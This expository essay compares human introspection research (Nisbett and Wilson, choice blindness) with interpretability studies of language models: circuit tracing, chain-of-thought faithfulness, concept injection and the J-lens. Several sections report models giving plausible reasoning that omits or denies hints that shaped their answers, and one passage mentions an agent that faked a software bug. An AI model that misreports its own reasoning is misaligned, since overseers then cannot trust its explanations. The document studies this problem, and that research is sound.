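Training a network to predict the next word can also produce steps that look much like human reasoning. Lindsey and colleagues had Claude 3.5 Haiku complete a sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it correctly produced "Austin." They found features for Texas that were active between the question and the answer. When they replaced these with features for California, taken from a similar sentence about Oakland, the answer changed to "Sacramento." Changing the state should have made no difference if the model had relied only on a memorized link between Dallas and Austin. The model did also have such a link, which operated alongside the two steps from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin.

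The same model writes rhyming couplets. Given a first line ending in "grab it," it produced a second line ending in "rabbit." Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the second line began, although the model outputs one word at a time and could have left the rhyme until the end. These features also affected the words in between. When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "rabbit" features, the model wrote a different line leading up to "habit." When they activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in a random sample of 25 poems, the next line ended with the chosen word 70% of the time. They call this selection of a rhyme in advance planning, though they found it in only about half of the poems they examined.

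These results support the comparison with people better than the addition result does. Someone asked about Dallas would probably think of Texas too, and many poets choose a rhyme before they write the line. Planning is also consistent with the trend-finding view. Lines by human poets lead up to their rhymes, so a model that anticipates the rhyme will predict the words before it more accurately. However, the likeness is in the order of the intermediate results, and it doesn't establish how the model gets from Dallas to Texas or whether a person gets there in a similar way.

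Anthropic has since released its tracing tools. Its *Open source circuit tracing* reports using them to study multi-step reasoning in Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, two small models from other companies.

### What an intervention can show

The California experiment is an intervention, meaning the researchers changed an internal state but not the input. If the proposed mechanism is right and the model looks up the capital of whichever state its features represent, then replacing the Texas features with California ones should make it output Sacramento.

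Such a replacement is more informative than a removal. Damage to almost any important part of a network will make some answers worse, so a wrong answer after the damage shows little about what the part did. It's much harder to explain why the output should change to the capital of California unless the features represented the state. Removal can also be convincing when researchers remove the part in one test and everything else in another, as Nanda and colleagues did to show that the network needed the five frequencies but not the rest.

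Interventions on a large model are harder to interpret, partly because researchers often have to push features well beyond their normal activity. To make Claude 3.5 Haiku produce a synonym of "small" instead of its opposite, Lindsey and colleagues set the synonym features to six times their usual strength, and the output changed only once the strength reached about four times the usual level. A network pushed this far may not work as it normally does.

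Interventions are also hard to interpret when a model has backup routes to an answer. If researchers suppress a feature and the answer stays the same, the model may not use that feature, or it may normally use it but reach the same answer by a shortcut when the feature is suppressed. An unchanged answer is therefore weaker evidence against a mechanism than a changed answer is for it.

Some of the apparent confirmation also comes from the method itself. Lindsey and colleagues held part of the network fixed during their interventions, which guaranteed that some internal effects would match their predictions. They therefore give most weight to changes in the model's final output. Their replacement model is only an approximation and doesn't explain attention. In one example, they could not trace a step that mattered to the answer because it passed through attention.

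"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" reports that its method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts tried, and that even the successful cases capture a small fraction of what the model does. The account of 36 + 59 simplifies one of those successes. It doesn't show how the model adds three-digit numbers, and newer models may add differently. Nanda and colleagues could make a stronger claim because their network had one layer and one task, and they could check all 12,769 possible inputs.

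Researchers can't run the same experiments on a child, such as replacing her memory of 6 + 9 with one of 9 + 9 to see whether her answer changes. They have to infer her steps from solution times, mistakes and what she says she did, as Siegler had to. So when a network seems to reason differently from a person, part of the uncertainty is about how the person reasons.

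## Whether a learner's explanation describes how it reached its answer

Siegler could trust children's accounts of how they added because their solution times agreed with those accounts. Learning from examples doesn't guarantee that a learner can describe its own mechanism. One language model, for example, added 36 and 59 by one method and described another. People often trust a language model's explanations because they expect a system that learned as a person does to be able to report its reasons as a person does. This expectation also overrates people, who often explain their choices confidently without identifying what influenced them.

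### What people miss about their own reasons

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, described experiments in which the researchers knew what had influenced people because they had arranged it. In one, 52 passersby judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned the stockings' position, and when the researchers asked about it directly, almost everyone denied that it had mattered.

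In another experiment, 81 students memorized pairs of words, such as "ocean" and "moon," and later did a word-association task. One prompt was to name a detergent, and the expected answer was "Tide." Memorizing related pairs doubled the share of students who gave the expected answers, from 10% to 20% on average. The students remembered the pairs but hardly ever gave them as a reason. They said that their mother used Tide, or that they liked the box. Some of them may have been right, because about half of those who gave an expected answer would have given it anyway, and the experiment can't show which half.

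Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, found a way to catch people giving reasons that could not be right. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked them to point to the more attractive face in each pair. For three of the pairs, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the photograph they had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it.

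People noticed at once in only 46 of 354 switched trials, or 13%. The figure rises to at most 26% if it includes those who said afterwards that they had noticed. Johansson told the BPS Research Digest that interviews had ruled out that people noticed but were afraid to say so. In a later experiment with tastes and smells, people detected no more than a third of the switches.

Some people justified the switched choice with a feature that only the wrong face had, such as dark hair when they had picked a blond woman. Others mentioned a feature of the face they had originally picked, so their explanation included at least part of their real reason. Independent raters found no difference in emotion, detail or certainty between explanations of real and switched choices. This shows that confidence and detail are poor evidence that an explanation is accurate, although it doesn't show that people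 make up their reasons for real choices. The choices were also quick and unimportant, and people may well be more accurate when explaining why they took a job.

### When human reports are accurate

Nisbett and Wilson proposed that people explain their behavior by applying general theories about what usually causes it. If so, an outsider with the same theories should give much the same explanations. Nisbett and Bellows tested this with a file about a woman applying for a job as a counselor. They varied five details, such as whether she was attractive, had an excellent academic record or had spilled coffee during her interview. Participants rated her on four qualities and reported how each detail had affected their ratings. Outsiders who had not read the file guessed what effect such details would have.

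| Rating | Correlation of participants' reports with actual effects | Correlation of participants' reports with outsiders' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

The participants were right about what had affected their ratings of intelligence, but so were the outsiders, whose guesses correlated with the actual effects at 0.98. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that an accurate report is evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than an outsider's guess. This standard is useful, and it applies equally well to language models. The results are less secure, since each correlation seems to be calculated from only five details, and critics who reanalyzed the data argued that participants did have some access to their reasons.

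On this account, people's reports are accurate when the real cause is noticeable and plausible and there are few other plausible causes. For example, a man who has just been punched by a stranger knows why he dislikes the stranger. Auto mechanics can explain reasonably well how they diagnosed a fault because they learned explicit rules for doing it. Nisbett and Wilson chose situations in which they expected people to be wrong, so we can't infer from their results how often everyday explanations are wrong.

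People can also credit a plausible cause that didn't lead them to their answer. In a 1931 experiment, Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung too far apart to reach at once. When people got stuck, he casually set one cord swinging, and most then thought of tying a weight to a cord to make a pendulum. Fewer than a third reported that the swinging cord had helped. Some had earlier watched him twirl a weight on a cord, and all of them credited that hint instead, although he had shown that it didn't help.

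People do know things about their own thinking that an outsider doesn't, such as what they are paying attention to and their intermediate results. Someone who multiplies 17 by 24 in her head can report that she got 340 and 68 and added them, but not how she remembered that 4 × 7 is 28. The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache (2026), in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, write that human introspection is genuine but largely limited to slow, step-by-step computation. That would explain why Siegler's children could report that they had counted.

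### Chain of thought

Language models can also write a chain of thought before their answer, usually to work through the problem step by step. The model generates each word from all the words before it, so it can use the steps it has written to reach its answer. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, it can write down 21, then 42, and use both to reach 49. A chain of thought can therefore influence the answer, unlike an explanation written afterward. Developers now train many models, called reasoning models, to write long chains of thought.

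*Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) calls a chain of thought faithful to the extent that its steps match the ones the model actually used. One sign of unfaithfulness is a pair of contradictory answers. For example, a model might answer yes both when asked whether river A is longer than river B and when asked whether B is longer than A, and give a different argument each time. The paper found that reasoning models were more faithful than other models, but not entirely faithful.

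Another test is to change the chain of thought and see whether the answer changes. Lanham and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, cut chains short, paraphrased them and added mistakes to them. If a mistake in an important step leaves the answer unchanged, the model probably didn't rely on that step. But a model could rely on every step it wrote and still leave out something that influenced its answer.

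Researchers look for such omissions by planting an influence, as the psychologists did with the stockings. In *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) hinted at answers to multiple-choice questions, for instance by showing examples whose right answer was always (A). When the hints pointed to wrong answers, accuracy fell by as much as 36 percentage points over 13 tasks. In their chains of thought, the models gave plausible arguments for the wrong answers and almost never mentioned the hints. The models tested, GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0, are now several generations old.

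Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, ran a similar test on reasoning models. They asked each question with and without a hint, such as a remark that a professor favored one of the options, and looked at the cases in which the model switched to the hinted answer:

mention rate = chains that mention using the hint / answers that the hint changed.

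When a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged this in its chain of thought 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 did so 39% of the time. *Can We Trust AI Explanations?* (2026) describes cases in which reasoning models even denied seeing a hint that had demonstrably affected their answers, much as the shoppers denied that position had mattered.

These rates shouldn't be applied to the models of 2026, and they also vary with the test. *Lie to Me* (2026) reviews an experiment in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than their ordinary counterparts, though the experiment used only one kind of hint. The rates also depend on which text researchers examine, because a reasoning model produces a long draft and then a shorter visible answer. *Lie to Me* cites evidence that the draft may be more faithful than the answer, and *Why Models Know But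 Don't Say* (2026) examines how the two differ in models with publicly available weights.

Leaving out a hint doesn't make the rest of a chain of thought false. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that a chain "can be faithful without hint verbalization." For example, a model might use a hint to decide which answer to check first and then check it properly. Its chain would omit the hint but still describe steps the model took. In METR's *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness,"* Von Arx, Deng and colleagues (2025) found that models nearly always showed their use of a hint when it was too complicated to use without written steps. So a chain of thought is most trustworthy when the model needs it to reach the answer, much as people can report slow computation better than fast.

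### Inserting a concept into a model

A model could describe its written steps correctly just by rereading them. To test whether it can report anything about its internal state, researchers must know what that state is. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports experiments in which Anthropic inserted a known concept into a model's internal activity. The usual method is to record the activity when someone asks the model about a concept, such as lightning, and subtract its average activity for other concepts. Adding the remaining pattern to the model's activity during an unrelated conversation inserts the concept without changing the text.

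*Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) uses a version of the test in which the researchers tell the model that they will inject a "thought" on half of the trials. They then ask whether it detects one and what it is about. A model that always answered yes would be right about detection half the time, but would hardly ever name the right concept.

Models sometimes notice and identify a pattern inserted into their internal activity. Claude Opus 4.1, for example, correctly identified an inserted pattern for "all caps." It reported an injected thought before writing anything related to the concept, so it could not have worked out the answer from its own words. According to Anthropic's 2025 announcement of the work, the model succeeded only about 20% of the time under the best conditions.

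This meets Nisbett and Wilson's standard, because an outsider reading the same conversation could not know which concept the researchers had inserted. But the model also described the thought as "overly intense," and according to the paper, such wording may be an embellishment prompted by the question. The same answer can therefore report a concept accurately and imitate a description of what noticing one is like.

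The inserted pattern might simply make the word for its concept more likely, so that the model outputs that word when asked. This would explain how the model names the concept but not how it detects that one was inserted. The detection might depend on something crude, such as a response to unusually strong activity, which would be little evidence of how the model reaches ordinary answers.

### Which internal states a model can report

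Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the states that a model can put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, measures how a small change in an internal state affects what the model is likely to output, now or later. It averages this effect over 1,000 texts:

J = average of (change in final state / small change in internal state).

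The final state determines the score of each possible next word. Suppose strengthening a certain pattern raises the later score for "spider" by 3 in one text and by 1 in another, so its average effect is 2. A pattern with a large average effect on "spider" makes the model more likely to produce that word in general, not just in one sentence.

When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it, the J-lens showed "soccer" just before the model answered "Soccer." After they swapped the pattern for soccer with the one for rugby, the model answered "Rugby." They then split the model's full representation of each concept into the part the J-lens captures and the rest, and repeated the swaps with each part.

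| What the researchers swapped | Swaps that put the new word among the five likeliest answers |
|---|---|
| J-lens patterns alone | 88% |
| J-lens part of the full representation | 59% |
| The rest of the representation | 5% |

The J-lens part typically accounted for only 6% to 7% of the representation's variance, but it produced nearly all of the effect on the model's answers. This is less surprising given that Gurnee and colleagues had chosen the patterns for their effect on output.

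More surprisingly, the model also uses these patterns to reason. When asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, it answered 8. The J-lens showed "spider," a word that appeared in neither the question nor the answer. Replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer to 6. Such swaps worked on 70% of 50 similar questions. So the model can report at least some of the intermediate results it uses.

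A person can describe her plan for where to go shopping, but not the adjustments that keep her upright. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) draws a similar distinction for a language model, and much of what the model does is like those adjustments. Given a passage in Spanish, it could name the language and continue the text. After Gurnee and colleagues swapped "Spanish" for "French," it named the language as French but kept writing in Spanish.

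The model also broke lines of text at about the right length while no numbers appeared in the J-lens. When the researchers asked how long the lines were, it answered 46, and numbers appeared there. Replacing the numbers in the forties with numbers in the sixties changed this answer to 65 but not where the model broke its lines. A correct report can therefore come from a different process than the behavior it describes.

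In an experiment that closely resembles the one with the switched faces, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes, such as better animal welfare and cheaper food, then started its answer with the option it had rejected. In 88% of cases the model went on to argue for that option. The J-lens meanwhile showed a strong "BUT," which never appeared in the model's answer. When the researchers instead started the answer with a factual error or with a choice that didn't suit someone else's stated interests, the model argued for the wrong option only 3% of the time.

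The two percentages can't be compared directly with the results for people, because learning to continue text would tend to make a model stay consistent with how an answer begins. The failures also look different, since most people apparently didn't notice the switch, while the model seems to have detected the conflict but not mentioned it. However, researchers can't use a J-lens to check what people noticed, and a few participants did question their own motives.

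The commentaries that Anthropic invited differ on how far to take the findings. Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the theory that the brain has a global workspace, a limited store of information available to many processes at once, see a close parallel between that theory and the findings. They suggest that the model's reports have limits like those behind choice blindness, but say that the evidence isn't yet sufficient. Butlin, Shiller and colleagues accept that some of the model's representations are specially available for report and reasoning, but are not convinced that these form a single system, because separate mechanisms might make them available. They also note that the J-lens can find only concepts that match single items in the model's vocabulary, so it may miss "sheepdog." For judging whether explanations are accurate, it is enough that a model can report some of its intermediate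 results, whether or not they belong to one workspace.

### Learning to explain

People and models can both give plausible explanations that leave out a cause, but they probably learn to do so in different ways. A child learns to give reasons by talking with other people. If she says that a fox is a dog because it has a tail, her father can show her that this is a bad reason by pointing out that cats have tails too, but he usually can't tell whether the tail was why she called it a dog. Nisbett and Wilson think this lack of feedback helps people keep believing mistaken explanations. For example, someone who blames his insomnia on stress can always find something stressful in his life.

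A language model learns explanations mostly from text in which people explain what people do. Like a child, it picks up a culture's theories about causes, but those theories are about people. A pupil who says that she carried the 1 is often right, because her teacher taught her the procedure along with the words for it. The model that added 36 and 59 gave the same explanation, but it had apparently learned the words separately from its method. We should therefore expect models to give wrong explanations where people do, and also in some cases where people's explanations are right.

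Training can also change behavior to fit an explanation. Gurnee and colleagues trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to discuss ethical principles whenever someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. In one test, the model summarized work in which an agent had faked a software bug. Nobody asked it to reflect, but its average dishonesty score, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.25 to 0.07. When the researchers suppressed the ethical concepts that the training had strengthened, the score rose to 0.22. Asking children for their reasons may affect them in a similar way, but this experiment can't show that.

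### Telling an accurate report from an imitated one

A learner can correctly explain how it reached an answer without drawing on the process it describes. To rule this out, researchers need cases in which the usual explanation is wrong. They could train two models, one that adds by carrying digits and one that combines an estimate with a last digit, on the same written explanations of addition. After confirming each model's method by intervention, they could ask both how they add. If both described carrying, the models would be repeating what they had read. If each described its own method, imitation would not account well for their answers.

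Such a test would also need an outside observer for comparison, as Nisbett and Bellows's did. A different model could read the same question and answer and guess how the first model reached that answer. The first model's report would be evidence of access to its own process only if it was more accurate than this guess. Most hint experiments lack this comparison, so even a model that mentions a hint might be inferring from the prompt that the hint probably affected its answer.

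The strongest evidence would come from changing the cause of an answer inside the model. An accurate explanation should then change along with the answer, and it should stay the same when researchers change something that doesn't affect the answer. In the experiments on lines of text and on Spanish, the model's reports failed this second condition because the swaps changed them without changing its behavior.

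In experiments on people, researchers can secretly change what influences a choice and ask outsiders to guess the reasons for it. The most informative experiments would use an influence that outsiders wouldn't suspect, such as the position of the stockings. If the people choosing reported this influence more often when it had affected them than when it hadn't, general theories about why people buy stockings could not explain their accuracy.
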